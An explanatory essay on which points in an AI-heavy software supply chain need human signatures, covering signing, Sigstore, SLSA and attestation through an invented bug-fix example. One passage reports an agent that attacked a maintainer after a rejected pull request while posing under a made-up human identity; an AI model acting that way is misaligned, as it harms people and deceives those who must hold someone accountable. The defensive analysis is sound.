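# Where People Should Have to Sign for Software Written by AI

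## How software reaches its users when AI writes much of it

Most programs contain much code that their makers did not write. A company that sells a payroll program writes part of it and takes the rest from libraries that other people publish, often for free, and those libraries depend on other libraries. Engineers call this arrangement the software supply chain. *Why Software Signing (Still) Matters* (Kalu and Davis, 2025) cites a Synopsys analysis that put open-source components, meaning code that anyone may read and reuse, at about 80% of a typical code base.

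Anyone who installs a program relies on many strangers. The usual technical safeguard is the digital signature, a piece of data that ties a file to the holder of a secret key. In June 1996 Microsoft announced Authenticode, a scheme for signing programs that people download through a browser. At that time the signer had normally written the software or employed the people who had. AI systems now write much of the world's code, and they also test, review, package and publish it. This raises two questions. At which points between the request for a change and its arrival on users' machines should a person or an organisation have to sign? And does a signature still mean anything when there are far more changes than people can read carefully?

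### How much of the code AI writes

Programmers keep source code in a repository, a store that records every change along with its author and date. Someone who wants to change the code opens a pull request, a proposed change that others can inspect and comment on. Accepting the proposal into the main code is called merging, and several figures companies publish refer to code at or near that point.

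In May 2026 Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its production code base, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The share had been in the low single digits in February 2025, and engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did in 2024. Google puts AI's share of its new code at 75%, up from 25% in October 2024 and 50% in the fall of 2025, as The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written* recounts. For Meta there is only a target. Internal documents that TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code* describes set the aim, for the last quarter of 2025, of having agents assist with 55% of code changes in certain groups. (An agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step work, such as writing and submitting code, with little supervision.)

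These percentages are hard to compare. The blog post *Google's 75% AI-generated code claim hides the real shift* points out that Google has not explained whether it counts lines, suggestions, pull requests or something else. Google's number also covers only new code. A line that an AI tool completed while an engineer was typing might count towards the 75% just as a change that an agent wrote overnight would. Still, the trend is the same everywhere, and in the most extreme cases projects start with no human-written code. OpenAI's *Harness engineering* describes a repository that was empty in late August 2025. The company's coding agent, Codex, generated the initial structure from a few existing templates. Five months later, the repository held about a million lines of code and had received roughly 1,500 pull requests.

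People still take part in this work, but how much they do is less clear than the companies' wording suggests. Google says that its developers review the AI-generated code. At Anthropic, engineers choose the work, review the changes and decide what to merge, according to WinBuzzer's *Anthropic Says Claude Now Writes 80% of Its Production Code* (2026). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which covers its AI laboratory Google DeepMind, found in October that some components of AI research are becoming automated but that humans remain involved. About 88% of code changes there still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), so roughly one in eight needed neither. The 88% is also a broad category, since steering an agent could mean redirecting it once and never reading the code.

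The share of AI-written code is harder to establish for public repositories. A developer who pastes in code from a chatbot and submits it under their own name leaves no reliable mark, so counts tend to cover only agents whose pull requests carry a recognisable signature. Amplifying's *Autonomy*, an index of such pull requests, covers repositories that belong to an organisation or have at least ten stars (users' bookmarks). In one reading, 45.5% of a sample of 268 merged agent pull requests had a human reviewer. In another, 55.7% of 230 did. Sampling error alone is about six percentage points either way for each figure, and the index is still changing its methods, so the figures support only a rough estimate of about half. The other half may include changes that somebody read and merged without leaving a review.

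### Hashes, keys and certificates

Software is signed the same way whether a person or an AI system wrote the code. Signing starts with a hash, a short string of fixed length computed from a file of any length. The common hash function SHA-256 produces 256 bits, usually displayed as 64 characters. Changing a single comma in the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. A user can therefore check a very large download by comparing 64 characters.

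Kalu and Davis note that a hash can confirm the content of a file but does not identify who published it. An attacker who can replace the file on a website can often replace the hash printed beside it too.

Key pairs fill that gap. A key pair is two numbers that a program generates together: a private key, which the owner keeps secret, and a public key, which anyone may have. To sign a file *m*, the owner's software computes the hash H(*m*) and combines it with the private key to give a signature, *s* = Sign(private key, H(*m*)). Anyone else can then run Verify(public key, H(*m*), *s*), which returns yes if the signature was made from exactly that file with the matching private key, and no otherwise. Schorlemmer, Burmane and colleagues (2025), in an introduction to software signing, caution that a valid signature doesn't show whether the software is any good.

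Anyone can generate a key pair and claim to be Microsoft, so users need a way to check whose key it is. Schorlemmer and colleagues describe the older remedies. Authors uploaded their public keys to key servers, many of which gave no strong guarantee of who had created a key, or met at "signing parties" to vouch for one another's keys in person. The more formal remedy is a certificate, a short signed document that binds a public key to an identity such as a company name or an email address. An organisation called a certificate authority checks the identity and signs the certificate. Computers come with a list of authorities that they accept. A computer uses the authority's key to check the certificate, then uses the key in the certificate to check the file.

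All this depends on how carefully the authority checked and on whether the owner keeps the private key secret. A thief who copies the key can produce signatures that pass verification. Once the theft is discovered, every signature made with that key becomes suspect, including the owner's, and the owner has to generate a new key and get it to everyone who needs it.

### One bug fix, from request to update

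Tablewright is an invented Python library that other programs use to read spreadsheet files. Three volunteers maintain it, one of them named Ruth, and thousands of programs depend on it, including a mid-sized company's payroll program. One day a user complains that surnames with accents come out garbled when the spreadsheet comes from an old office program, which stored accented letters under different numeric codes.

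The complaint becomes an issue, which is an entry in the repository's to-do list and the first artifact in the chain. A person usually writes the issue, as here, and Ruth hands it to an agent with a one-line instruction. AI agents have begun to find tasks as well. Google DeepMind (2025) built CodeMender, an agent that repairs security flaws and has sent 72 fixes to open-source projects, and companies can now try a preview version, according to The Stack's *Google joins AI vulnerability fight with code fixing agent*.

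Next the agent reads the relevant code and writes a plan covering where the fault probably lies, what to change, and which assumptions to test. The plan is often just a text file. In a talk that OpenAI hosted in December 2025, an engineer showed a run of about 12 hours during which Codex kept updating such a file so that people could follow its progress. Ruth could read the plan for tablewright, but nothing in the process requires her to.

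The agent then writes the code and produces a diff, a list of the lines to remove and add, which here is 40 lines long. Short diffs are easy to read but can still be hard to judge. In one of Google DeepMind's examples, the final fix changed only a few lines. The crash report pointed to a heap buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of a block of memory, but the underlying fault was in how the program tracked nested elements while reading an XML file. A reviewer with only the patch and the crash report would have had trouble explaining why those lines were the right ones to change.

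To repair the surnames, tablewright has to guess which numeric code a file uses. The agent adds a dependency, an outside package that the code needs in order to run, instead of writing that part itself. It picks a small library called charguess (also invented), and the artifact is one new line in the file that lists tablewright's requirements. Engineers used to compare candidates and make this choice themselves, and Schorlemmer and colleagues observe that in choosing components they are also choosing whom to trust. When an agent writes the whole change, it normally makes the choice too. Ruth sees only the new line, which brings in several thousand lines by an author she has never heard of, plus whatever charguess itself depends on.

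Tests are small programs that run the code on known inputs and compare the results with the right answers. The agent writes some new ones for accented names and runs them with the old ones, leaving test files and a log of passes and failures. Agents do this for longer than most people would tolerate. In one seven-hour run described in the OpenAI talk, Codex iterated on tests for more than 200 turns to produce a diff of about 500 lines. This check is weak because the same agent wrote both the fix and the tests. If it misunderstood the complaint, the tests will probably contain the same misunderstanding and pass anyway.

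The agent opens a pull request. A second AI system may comment on it before Ruth reads it, and Codex reviews every internal pull request at OpenAI. Ruth reads the 40 lines for about five minutes, finds nothing wrong, and approves and merges the change. This leaves the review comments, a record of her approval and a new commit, which is a saved state of the repository identified by a hash. The large companies say a person still usually decides whether to merge. In open-source projects, an agent's work has about an even chance of getting a recorded human review, according to Amplifying's numbers.

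The published shares of AI-written code have little bearing on the steps after the merge, most of which were automated well before coding agents existed. When Ruth marks the new state of the repository as version 4.2, she starts a build pipeline, an automated system, commonly on a rented server, that turns source code into the package file users install. The pipeline can also produce signed provenance, a record of where the package came from and how it was made. GitHub, which hosts many of these repositories, offers a service in which the build job itself obtains a certificate listing the repository, the branch, the exact version of the source code and the event that started the build, so Ruth never handles a key. People used to write the pipeline's instructions, but agents can now write those too, as Codex did for OpenAI's empty repository.

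During the build, another tool generates the software bill of materials, or SBOM, a machine-readable list of the components in the package. For tablewright 4.2, the list includes charguess, typically with its version and origin. A person could write the list by hand for a small package, but in practice a program does it.

The pipeline then uploads everything to a registry, a public service from which software packages are installed. Python's registry, PyPI, indexes more than 670,000 packages. The artifact is a release, which consists of the file, its version number and its hash, and is available to anyone. Whether a person publishes it depends partly on how publishing is defined, because the pipeline does the uploading and Ruth has only marked a version number, a step that some projects also automate.

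At the payroll company, a bot detects version 4.2 and opens its own pull request to update a lock file, which records the exact version and hash of every package the payroll program uses. Once the company merges the request, its automated pipeline rebuilds the program and deploys it to the servers, sometimes after an employee has clicked to allow the deployment. This leaves a new running version and a log entry. The package may not have come straight from PyPI. Kalu and Davis describe companies that fetch packages through their own caches, public mirrors that keep copies around the world, and closed networks to which someone carries the files on a removable drive. They count the parties involved in each route, including the user: two when the author hands over a file directly, three with a registry in between, and four with a mirror or cache as well. Unlike PyPI's check of the uploader's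 login, a signature can travel with a copy of the file.

Finally, the payroll company's app downloads its new version overnight to customers' office computers. Thousands of other programs take in tablewright 4.2 the next time their pipelines run. Kalu and Davis note that machines start a significant fraction of all registry downloads, so a new release can spread widely before any person has looked at it. By the end of the week, the 40 lines and charguess are handling names and salaries at firms where nobody has heard of either package. Ruth has read the change once, and the only signature on the file came from the build job.

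## What a signature proves and what a person adds to it

The build job's signature on tablewright 4.2 is valid, but it doesn't show that anyone competent checked the package or would answer for it. A customer of the payroll company might still infer both from it. People can read at least seven claims into a software signature, and cryptography alone can establish only two of them.

| Claim | What can establish it | Tablewright 4.2 |
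|---|---|---|
| Nobody has altered the file since signing | The signature check | Yes |
| Someone or something used a particular private key | The signature check | Yes |
| A named identity controlled the key | A certificate, if the authority checked properly and nobody stole the key | Yes, but the identity is a build job |
| A person was present | Fresh evidence from a device, such as a touch on a hardware key | No evidence |
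| That person had authority | An organisation's rules on who may sign | Ruth may publish releases, but the signature does not show it |
| That person examined the software and understood it | Nothing technical; questioning the person comes closest | Ruth read 40 lines and none of charguess |
| That person accepts responsibility | A commitment that custom, contract or law makes binding | Nobody has made one |

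### From the key to the person

The signature check settles the claims about the file and the key, as long as nobody has broken the hash function or the signature scheme. The claim about identity depends on a certificate authority or login service, and cryptography only protects its answer from tampering, whether or not that answer is right. If a thief logs in as Ruth, the certificate will name Ruth. Kalu and Davis count accountability among the core guarantees of signing. They are right in the sense that a signature gives users a name to pursue when something goes wrong, but it doesn't mean the named person agreed to anything.

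The cryptographer Bruce Schneier argued in *Why Digital Signatures Are Not Signatures* (2000) that a signature ties a document to the computer that signed it but not to its owner. He had signed thousands of electronic documents, and his computer had done the calculation every time. Stronger mathematics cannot change that. Any program that can use the key on Ruth's laptop, whether malware or an agent she installed herself, can produce signatures as valid as hers.

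Proof of presence is evidence that a person took part in an action, such as completing a second login step or touching a small hardware key. *Context-Aware Trust Verification for Identity-Based Software Signing* (Okafor, Davis and Torres-Arias, 2024) proposes DiVerify, a system that attaches to the signature some of the evidence needed for such proof. A login service vouches for the signer's identity, a hardware key shows that the signer possesses it, and a device fingerprint indicates which machine they used. DiVerify ties every claim to a random number for that signing session, so an attacker can't combine a login captured yesterday with a hardware key's response today. A separate component measures the signing program, because a compromised program could report anything about itself. The proof has the form ⟨*scopes*, *attestation*, *pk*⟩, where *scopes* are the claims about the signer,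 *attestation* is the measurement of the signing program, and *pk* is the key for that signature. The user's software checks the proof against a written policy before it accepts the file.

A thief with Ruth's login can still sign if the policy requires only proof of identity, but would also need her hardware key if the policy requires proof of possession. The version of DiVerify that fits most easily into existing services doesn't measure the signing program, so it does not stop an attacker who has tampered with that program. The strongest version needs special processors, but the overhead is otherwise small. Signing took under 400 milliseconds, and the extra data came to less than 1.6% of the size of an average PyPI package.

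A hardware key that doesn't require a touch can prove possession all night while plugged into an unattended laptop, so proof of possession doesn't show that anyone was present. A touch shows that somebody was at the computer, but not what they believed they were approving.

Authority to approve code comes from an organisation. Software can check an approver's name against a list, but someone has to decide who belongs on the list and remove people who leave. It is harder still to establish that an approver understands the code, and reviewers of AI-written code care about this. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, who said they gave more weight to independent reasoning than to tests or explanations before approving an AI-written pull request. They also said they valued clear statements of ownership. These findings are self-reports, not observations of actual reviews.

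Many projects have written policies that require contributors to understand what they submit and take responsibility for it. Of the 118 AI policies that *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026) examined, 88 require a human in the contribution process. The policy of Selenium, a tool for testing websites, tells contributors that they must "read, review, and understand" all AI output before they ask for a review. A contributor can agree to that without reading any of the output, but the project gains a commitment it can hold the contributor to, provided it knows who the contributor is.

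### Who attests, and to what

An attestation is a signed statement about a particular piece of software. In a human attestation, an identified person makes the statement and accepts responsibility for it, as Ruth would if she signed the words "I have read this change and the source code of charguess, and I will answer for both." In an institutional attestation, someone, usually an officer, signs in the name of an organisation, as when the payroll company's head of security signs a statement that the company tests every release. In a machine attestation, a system automatically issues a statement about what it observed or did, such as the build job's statement that it made this file from that commit.

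The EU's eIDAS regulation draws a similar line between people and organisations by treating electronic signatures and electronic seals separately. A guide from DOME Marketplace, a European market for cloud services, explains that a natural person issues a signature, while a legal person, such as a company, creates a seal. A seal is meant to ensure the origin and integrity of data, which is less than an officer does by committing a company to the truth of a statement.

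Provenance, approval and certification are easy to confuse with attestation. Provenance is the record of a package's origin. It may be unsigned, and it becomes an attestation when a person or system signs it. Approval is a recorded act that lets a change, release or deployment go ahead. Ruth approved the pull request without stating what she had read. Certification is an independent body's finding that a product or organisation meets a published standard. The certificates that bind keys to identities involve no such finding about the software, despite their name.

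### Hard cases

Suppose Ruth's agent signs a commit with the key on her laptop while she is asleep. The signature is valid and names Ruth, though in substance a machine made the attestation. She may still have to answer for it, as a manager might after lending out the company stamp, but that depends on what she agreed with the other maintainers, not on the signature. The obvious remedy is to give the agent its own key and identity, with Ruth on record as the person it works for.

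An agent working in a browser where Ruth is logged in doesn't need a key to approve a change. The website receives a click on "approve" from her session and can't reliably determine who clicked. If she completed a second login step that morning, that proves only that she was present then. The site could require her to touch her hardware key for each approval and tie the touch to the hash of the change, much as DiVerify ties its evidence to one signing session. A compromised browser could still display one change and submit another.

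The bug fix in tablewright raises a different problem, because Ruth both gave the task to the agent and approved the result. *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (2026) argues that the person who directs an AI system is the author of the contribution, however much of the code the system wrote. It also cites NQA-1, a quality standard for nuclear facilities, which requires someone other than the originator to verify the work. By those standards, Ruth approved her own change and tablewright 4.2 had no independent reviewer, even though the pull request lists the agent as author and Ruth as reviewer. Her review still had some value because she had not written the code, but she was badly placed to notice a mistake in her own one-line instruction.

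She might also have read only an AI summary. In the same work on scientific software, AI-written summaries of session logs abbreviated or obscured the agent's actual decisions. The work suggests giving the agent standing instructions to preserve the important ones. Someone who has read only a summary can honestly attest to that, and can accept responsibility for the change, as executives do for long documents they have never read in full. But they cannot honestly attest to having examined the code, so a useful attestation has to name what the signer read.

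Finally, a person can sign a policy once and leave software to apply it thousands of times. In October, GitHub (2026) made a setting called assisted permissions generally available for its coding assistant, Copilot. When Copilot asks to run a command, open a web address or reach part of the file system, a language model evaluates the request. Clearly safe requests go ahead, and the rest wait for the user. The user who chose this setting has at most vouched for the policy, so the requests that the model lets through should not be counted as human approvals.

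The value of a person's signature on a rule for accepting changes depends on whether they could foresee what the rule would accept. A signer can work out beforehand what "accept updates that change only a version number" will let through. Nobody can do that for "accept whatever the model considers clearly safe," though a careful signer could test the model on past requests and vouch for its error rate.

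### Whether an AI can attest

One objection to the whole idea of machine attestation is that nobody can hold an AI system to account. Set out in full, the argument runs:

1. To attest is to assert something formally.
2. Only a speaker whom others can sanction for breaking the rules of assertion can assert anything.
3. Sanctions require a speaker for whom losing credibility is bad.
4. AI systems have no interests, so losing credibility is not bad for them.
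5. AI systems therefore cannot assert anything, and so they cannot attest.

The reasoning about sanctions comes from Butlin and Viebahn (2025), who treat assertion in *AI assertion* as a social practice governed by norms. On this view, as Williams and Bayne (2024) explain in *Chatting with Bots*, a sanction requires that listeners keep track of the speaker's credibility, that the speaker is sensitive to this, and that losing credibility is bad for the speaker. Users can keep track of how often a chatbot is right, and training on human ratings may make a model sensitive to their verdicts. The argument therefore depends on whether anything is bad for the model. Butlin and Viebahn imagine a thermometer that recalibrates itself after enough presses of a button for reporting wrong readings. It responds to criticism, but it still doesn't seem to assert anything or to be open to sanction. They suggest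 that having interests would probably require consciousness, or caring about something, and they saw little reason to think the chatbots of the time had either.

The premise about interests is open to dispute, especially for agents that pursue a goal for days, and there is no agreed test for caring. For software, though, the argument's first step is weaker. Attesting can involve two acts, reporting a fact and accepting responsibility, and only the second requires someone who can be sanctioned. A nurse can rely on the thermometer's reading even if the thermometer asserts nothing. Similarly, a build job can report that it made a file with a certain hash from a certain commit, and the report is useful if the job is reliable and attackers cannot interfere with it. An AI reviewer can also report which files it opened and which tests it ran.

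Neither a build job nor an AI reviewer can accept responsibility. In *Can AI be Accountable?*, Kun (2025) says that an agent is accountable to a forum, meaning a body that judges its conduct, if the forum can request information about its actions, discuss that information with it and sanction it. A build job can supply the information, and an AI reviewer may be able to discuss it too, but a court cannot usefully fine either of them. Most of the objection therefore still holds in a narrower form, which is that machines can attest to facts, but a machine's signature is not enough where the purpose of signing is to make somebody answerable.

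*No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act* (Jülich, 2026) proposes that machines should make categorical public claims in high-stakes matters only with a certificate that people can check and contest. The certificate gives grounds for the claim but doesn't make anyone responsible for it. Accepting responsibility doesn't supply the grounds either, since Ruth could promise to answer for charguess without ever opening it. Users would then have someone to blame, and Ruth might have a reason to look at the code, but users would learn nothing about the code from her promise.

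Some philosophers hold that machines speak as proxies for people or companies. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) discusses the argument that if an airport loudspeaker announcement is an assertion when an employee makes it, it should also be one when a computer makes it. On the proxy view, the airline could be making the assertion in both cases. Williams and Bayne object that ordinary proxy speech has a clear principal, such as a father who sends his daughter to buy flour. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* also questions whether naming the owner fills the responsibility gap.

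A software agent can have no identifiable principal. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) examines a case in which an agent running on OpenClaw, an open-source agent system, attacked an open-source maintainer after its pull request was rejected. The agent used an invented human identity, and nobody could identify the person running it. Even if it had signed every commit with a valid key, the maintainer would have had no one to complain to. A project that wants someone to answer for the work has to establish who that is before accepting it.

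### Recording who made, reviewed and owns a change

Even a simple record of AI involvement can be wrong. Version 1.117 of VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, switched on a default that named Copilot as co-author in commit messages. The Decoder's *Microsoft caught sneaking "Co-Authored-by Copilot" into VS Code commits* reported that the line appeared even for developers who had turned the AI features off, and that a principal engineer had approved the change without any description. Microsoft's release history, as quoted in Attested Delivery's *Recording AI Authorship in Provenance*, confirms that this happened with AI features disabled and attributes it to a bug that credited Copilot with completions from elsewhere. The developer behind the change promised to restore the old default in version 1.119, but according to the release history, that happened in 1.118 and the permanent fixes came in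 1.119.

In Git, which most projects use to track changes, a commit's signature covers the message as well as the files. Developers who signed the affected commits therefore put valid signatures on a false statement they may never have seen.

Attested Delivery recommends a separate "Assisted-by" line that names the tool and model. The Linux kernel uses one and reserves the sign-off for people. A build job can copy these lines into its signed provenance so the information stays with the package. This depends on contributors honestly disclosing what they used.

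Kainan and Hershman (2026) propose a much fuller record in *Agentic process evidence*. They work at JFrog, which sells software for storing and distributing packages. In their design, a collector that the agent cannot alter saves a log of each session, including prompts, tool calls and results. Once the work becomes a commit, the collector signs a statement that lists the commit, the hashes of the logs, the models, an owner and any reviewers. Before a merge or release, a gate checks the signature, compares the hashes and blocks the change if the evidence is missing. They warn that a valid signature does not show that the statement is true or complete, and they report no results from using the design.

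Such a record could reduce what *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) calls reviewability debt, the work left to reviewers when a change arrives with its rationale, validation, context or ownership unresolved. Reviewers might find answers to some of their questions in the logs, though somebody still has to read them. The record is weakest on ownership. The format requires an owner, defined as the accountable user, but the collector produces the statement, so the person it names may never have agreed to own the change. In the design's example of an AI code reviewer, the owner is a team's email address. A human attestation would need a named person to sign that they accept ownership.

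Koch (2026), in *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition*, deals with a related problem: what an organisation should let each piece of evidence prove before it takes a step such as a merge or a deployment. Every source of evidence gets a fixed list of properties it can establish. If *e* is an item of evidence, then in slightly simplified notation

Trusted(*e*) = Claimed(*e*) ∩ Permitted(source of *e*).

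A claim has enough support only if the passing evidence, taken together, is trusted to establish every property the claim requires, and no relevant evidence contradicts it. Suppose the payroll company requires two properties for an update, "tests pass" and "an authorised person agreed." A test log that lists both can establish only the first, because a test tool cannot establish that an authorised person agreed. In the strict version, the gate rejects the whole log because it lists a property it cannot establish. Similarly, a review by a language model cannot establish that the reviewer was independent of the organisation.

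Koch also limits each approval to an exact version of the software and a fixed period, and the system checks the approval again just before the approved step runs. The design has passed tests on prepared scenarios but has no record in production. If Ruth approved the 40 lines and the agent then added a 41st, the hash would change and her approval would lapse. She would have to approve again, and every check would still pass if she did so without looking at the code.

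## How machines sign software with Sigstore and SLSA

Ruth has never handled a signing key for tablewright, but version 4.2 has a valid signature because the build job signed it with Sigstore, a public service for signing software without keeping long-term keys. Sigstore includes a certificate authority called Fulcio, a public log of signatures called Rekor, and a program called Cosign that people and build jobs can use to make and check signatures.

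### From login to log entry

Sigstore's documentation sets out the process, which looks like this when the tablewright build job is the signer:

1. The signing program generates a new key pair in the computer's memory. It never writes the private key to disk.
2. The program gets an identity token, a short message in which a login service confirms who or what is asking. GitHub gives the build job a token that names tablewright's repository and the workflow file that runs the build. A person would log in with a Google, Microsoft or GitHub account instead.
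3. The program sends the token and the public key to Fulcio. Fulcio checks the token, issues a certificate that binds the key to the identity, and adds the certificate to a public log. The certificate lasts about ten minutes, according to a guide from the vendor Evertrust.
4. The program hashes the package and signs the hash with the private key.
5. The program sends the hash, the signature and the certificate to Rekor, which adds an entry and returns a proof that the log contains it. In the current version of Rekor, a separate service supplies a signed timestamp.
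6. The program destroys the private key.

The payroll company's software later downloads the package along with the signature, certificate, timestamp and log proof. It checks that the signature matches the file and the key, that Fulcio issued the certificate, that the log contains the entry, and that

certificate issued ≤ time of signing ≤ certificate expired.

The payroll company also has to check that the identity in the certificate is the one it expects. Anyone with a Google account can get a certificate from Fulcio, so an attacker could sign a malicious copy of tablewright under their own name and pass every other check. The company therefore needs to know beforehand which repository and workflow tablewright's releases come from.

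### What the log adds

A Sigstore key exists for only minutes, so an attacker has little time to steal it, whereas a long-lived key can leak years after its owner created it. The Sigstore certificate has expired by the time most users install the package, but the timestamp and log entry show that the build job signed while the certificate was still valid.

The log also makes misuse easier to discover. A thief who gets into Ruth's account can obtain a certificate in her name, because Fulcio accepts a valid login token as proof of identity. But Sigstore's *Security model* requires users' software to reject any certificate missing from the public log, so the thief has to leave a public record. By contrast, a thief with a stolen long-lived key could sign a file for a single victim without anyone else ever seeing the signature.

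This only works if Rekor's operators cannot rewrite the log unnoticed. Rekor stores its entries in a Merkle tree. It hashes every entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash, the root, remains. Rekor signs the root. Anyone who kept an old signed root can recompute it from the log's current copy of the entries it covered, and a mismatch proves that somebody changed them. To prove that the tree contains a particular entry, Rekor supplies only one hash from each layer, or about log₂(*n*) hashes for *n* entries. For a billion entries, that is 30 hashes, which take up less than a kilobyte.

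A dishonest operator could still show one version of the log to Ruth and another to a victim. The usual defence is to have outside parties, called witnesses, compare and countersign the roots. Sigstore promised to build witnessing into the log when it announced the current version in *Rekor v2 GA*.

Somebody also has to watch the log. Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) describes rekor-monitor, a tool that can alert maintainers to new signatures for their packages. Sigstore assumes in its documentation that signers watch for unexpected uses of their identity. This seems optimistic, since the 17 practitioners interviewed for *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (2025) said very little about monitoring or witnessing, although eight of them used Rekor. In early 2026, Sigstore (2026) reported that work was under way on a website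 for monitoring the log, which might help volunteers like Ruth. Without something like it, she would probably learn of a forged release from her users, and the log would mainly help investigators afterwards.

### A signed statement and the policy that reads it

A bare signature on a file has no stated meaning. It might mean "we built this," "we tested this" or "this is safe to deploy," so the signer and the user have to agree on which. An attestation includes the meaning in the signed text. The common format comes from in-toto, a project for recording the steps of a software supply chain. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a standard that grades how well source code and builds are protected, recommends this format.

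An in-toto statement has a subject, which identifies the software by its hash, a predicate type, which identifies the kind of claim, and a predicate, which contains the claim itself. The signer puts the statement in an envelope and signs it. For tablewright 4.2, a shortened version with simplified names might look like this:

```
payloadType: in-toto statement
payload:
  subject:
    name: tablewright-4.2.tar.gz
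    sha256: 9c41...e7
  predicateType: SLSA build provenance, version 1
  predicate:
    buildType: GitHub workflow
    externalParameters:
      repository: tablewright/tablewright
      ref: refs/tags/4.2
      workflow: release.yml
    resolvedDependencies:
      gitCommit: 7b20...1d
    builder: GitHub-hosted machine
signatures:
  - sig: MEUCIQ...
```

The external parameters are the inputs that someone outside the build service can control. They need the most careful checking, because an attacker who can start a build could ask GitHub to build something else and would get an accurate, validly signed statement about it. The payroll company's software first checks the signature and compares the hash in the subject with the hash of the downloaded file. It then applies a policy such as this one:

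| Field | Required value | What the rule stops |
|---|---|---|
| Builder | GitHub-hosted machine | A build on a computer the attacker controls |
| Repository | tablewright/tablewright | A build from an altered copy of the project |
| Workflow | release.yml | A build that follows different instructions |
| Ref | Any version tag | A build from unfinished or experimental code |
| Any other external parameter | None allowed | An extra input that changes what the build does |

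SLSA allows a project to publish these rules itself, but an attacker must not be able to change them alone. A user can also accept the first version they see and raise an alert if later provenance looks different, though this offers no protection if the first version was already bad. A third option is to tie the package name permanently to a repository, as the Go programming language does.

People can use the format too. Ruth could log in to Sigstore and sign an attestation about her review, with a predicate that lists what she read, and the payroll company's policy could require one.

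### What the SLSA Build levels require

A provenance statement is only as reliable as the system that wrote it. If Ruth built the package on her laptop, malware there could alter the package and write a false statement to match. SLSA's Build track grades build systems by how hard this would be. (A separate Source track covers how projects control changes to their code.)

| Level | What the build system has to do | What this protects against |
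|---|---|---|
| Build L1 | Generate provenance that identifies the package by its hash and describes how it came about. Nobody has to sign it. | Mistakes, such as releasing from the wrong commit |
| Build L2 | Run on a hosted service instead of somebody's own computer, and have that service generate and sign the provenance | Changes to the package after the build |
| Build L3 | Also isolate every build from the others, and keep the signing key away from the project's own build steps | Tampering during the build, including by insiders or with stolen credentials |

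Provenance at level 1 is trivial to forge. At level 2, forging it requires a deliberate attack, but the attack may be easy because the project's own build instructions may run close enough to the signing process to interfere with it. At level 3, the build service must start every build in a fresh environment. A build must not be able to affect another running at the same time, leave anything behind for the next, or plant false files in a cache that other builds use.

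Even level 3 covers only the build. It doesn't protect against a malicious employee of the build service, and it doesn't measure the quality of the code or the honesty of its makers. A package's level is independent of its dependencies' levels, so tablewright could reach level 3 even if its dependency charguess had no provenance. Level 3 also doesn't stop a project from running a risky build. An attacker who gains control of a project's release workflow can get genuine provenance for malicious code, as happened in the compromise of the JavaScript project TanStack.

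### Trusted publishing

Signing a package is separate from uploading it to a registry. Maintainers traditionally uploaded with a password or a token, a long secret string that works for anyone who copies it. With trusted publishing, Ruth instead registers tablewright's release workflow with PyPI once, and from then on the workflow proves its identity with a short-lived message from GitHub, much as it does to Fulcio. She doesn't have to keep an upload token in a settings file, where a thief or an agent with access to the repository might find it.

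Trusted publishing doesn't help if an attacker can still upload through a maintainer's account. Axios is a popular library on npm, the JavaScript registry. In March 2026 someone took over its lead maintainer's npm account and used it to release two versions containing malware. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examined whether users can detect such attacks from missing evidence. A hand upload skips the project's workflow, so it can lack the provenance that earlier releases had. Since November 2025, pnpm, a program that installs npm packages, has had an optional setting that refuses any release with weaker evidence than an earlier one.

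The setting blocked the latest versions of only 16 of the 1,000 most-downloaded npm packages, and 14 of those failures came from a single security fix that a maintainer had published by hand for an older version of the semver package. But it offers limited protection. Only 17.5% of the packages that attackers had hit with malware had earlier releases with the kind of evidence the setting compares. Santos-Grueiro also reconstructed 41 malicious releases from 12 incidents involving stolen credentials. The setting flagged 17 of them, but in 15 of those cases the attackers could have added the missing evidence with the access they already had.

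No variant of the rule could distinguish a recent fix published by hand from an attack. The records show how someone published a release, but not whether the maintainer agreed to it. A much cruder rule, refusing any release less than a day old, blocked 36 of the 41 malicious releases. It works because someone else usually discovers the malware within a day, so it would work less well if everyone waited. Newer versions of pnpm rank releases highest when someone approved them with a second login factor, which puts proof that a person was present above the identity of a workflow.

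### Delegated checks and independent rebuilds

Checking provenance for every component can be a lot of work, since a program like the payroll company's may have hundreds of direct and indirect dependencies. SLSA therefore defines a verification summary attestation, a signed statement that a verifier has already checked a package against a policy. It identifies the verifier, the package, the policy, the result and the SLSA level the package reached. It can also include the number of dependencies at each level. In SLSA's example, a package passes at Build L3 and has five dependencies at level 3, seven at level 2 and one at level 1.

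The payroll company could then check one summary instead of hundreds of provenance files. A software vendor can also use a summary to show that its product passed, without revealing its suppliers or build process. But users have to trust the verifier. If the verifier had a lax policy or an attacker took it over, every summary it signed could be wrong, and users would have no easy way to tell.

Independent rebuilding reduces the need to trust the original build service. Another party builds the same source code on its own machines and compares the result with the published package. This could expose an attack like the one on the software company SolarWinds, where intruders planted a program in the build system that added malicious code to every build. A signature from that build system would have been valid, but a clean rebuild would have produced a different file.

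Rebuilding is easiest when the build is reproducible, meaning the same source code, tools and instructions always produce exactly the same file. Many builds are not, because they record the time or list files in an order that varies. The rebuilder also needs to know which source code, tools and instructions to use. Solarin, Kalu and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility is Not Enough*, call a package verifiable if an outsider can recover this information from public records and reproduce an equivalent package.

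An automated system tested 34,005 packages from npm, PyPI and the main registries for the languages Rust and Ruby. For each package, it searched for the source commit, rebuilt the package with standard commands and compared the result with the published version. It accepted exact copies, packages whose files matched once it ignored details such as timestamps, and packages that differed only in content that does not run, such as documentation. Between 53% and 87% of completed rebuilds passed, depending on the registry.

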